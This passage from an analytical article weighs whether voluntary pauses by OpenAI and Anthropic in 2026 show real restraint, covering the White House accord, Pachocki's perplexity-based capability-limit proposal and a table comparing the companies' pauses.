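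The White House accord commits its signatories to much less. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Altman said that the signatories had agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. In late November he was still suggesting what those standards might measure, so the companies had evidently not settled them.

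### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

Altman was promoting an essay that Pachocki had published on 22 November. In it, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on capability limits and promise not to cross them until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example he gave was a successor to the current tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. He warned that AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, probably faster than safety research could adapt.

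He wanted to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* tokens, if the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually came next at each point, then

$$\text{log-perplexity}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower score means better predictions. Pachocki put GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at 0.91. If the scores use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent, and GPT-4 about 40 per cent. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, or about 45 per cent. He expects new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50 per cent.

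These differences are small, and perplexity does not directly measure what a model can do. A model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer before it answers, which leaves its perplexity unchanged. thezvi noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Developers also use different training data, test data and ways of dividing text into tokens, so they would first have to agree on how to compare their scores. Pachocki acknowledged the main problems and proposed using other measurements too.

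The proposal is still a serious attempt to solve a problem that competitor clauses leave open, where each company treats the other as its reason to go ahead. A common limit that each could verify would remove that excuse. OpenAI also gave something up by publishing its scores, because competitors can use them to judge its progress.

Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin. The day after he published the essay, Infobae found no signed agreement and no public response from other laboratories. OpenAI repeated the idea in a statement on 30 November, adding that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. It called this a commitment that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make. Altman was more cautious. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*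 (2026), he called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI has not promised to stop at any particular score if other laboratories refuse.

### Would they have stopped for longer?

The companies' decisions from August to November compare as follows. In every case the company that imposed the pause could also end it.

| Decision | Did written policy require it? | How long it lasted | Known cost |
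|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops Astra work with inadequate security | Largely, though OpenAI acted before classifying Astra as Critical | From 7 August until each project met the new standard | Major engineering work and delays |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Apparently the leaders' choice | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold after that | Delayed research |
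| OpenAI pauses its most capable models in September | Possibly, because Astra was Critical; OpenAI presented it as a decision | End date not announced | "Real competitive cost", with no figure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | A planned October release |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | Apparently the leaders' choice | Several weeks | Not stated |
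| Anthropic holds back new advanced models | Unclear | Until its classifiers improve | Lost sales, with no figure |
| Anthropic postpones pre-training | Apparently the leaders' choice | At least six weeks | Part of any lead, and more than 100 staff reassigned |

These events can be read as evidence that AI developers can show restraint without binding promises. The strongest example is Anthropic, which postponed its most important training run less than a year after withdrawing its commitment to pause, though no incident forced it to. Earlier in the year, it had also kept its Mythos models from general release for about four months. Amodei did not publicly explain what the company had given up by doing so until October, which suggests that publicity was not its main motive.

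A sceptic could conclude that restraint lasts only while leaders and public opinion favour it. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that embarrassed it, and it was selling a new flagship model within two months of the September pause. Anthropic chose a delay short enough to keep its autumn products on schedule. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published on thezvi, sets Amodei's list of costly decisions, which includes the Mythos delay and support for export controls, beside reasons for doubt from a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin points to deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and Anthropic's comment after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will find it hard to accept any pause that would let a competitor overtake it.

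Both readings predict roughly what happened, because the developers lost fairly little from any of the pauses. In the invented example, a developer over its threshold would lose 10 from a long pause. Suppose it would lose only 2 from a six-week delay. If it values averting the harm at 3, it will accept the six-week delay even without a promise, but will refuse the long pause unless it would lose more than 7 by breaking its promise. Voluntary delays of a few weeks are therefore weak evidence of what the same company would do if it needed to pause for two years.

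Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would discover this and then act on it. Amodei also writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. OpenAI wants shared standards so that caution does not put a company at a disadvantage. Both companies are admitting that voluntary pauses may not be enough, though neither is neutral, since each would benefit from rules that also restrained its rivals.

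January will be a somewhat better test. If Anthropic's security work is unfinished and a competitor has just released a stronger model, Anthropic's leaders will have to decide whether to extend a delay that nobody can enforce.
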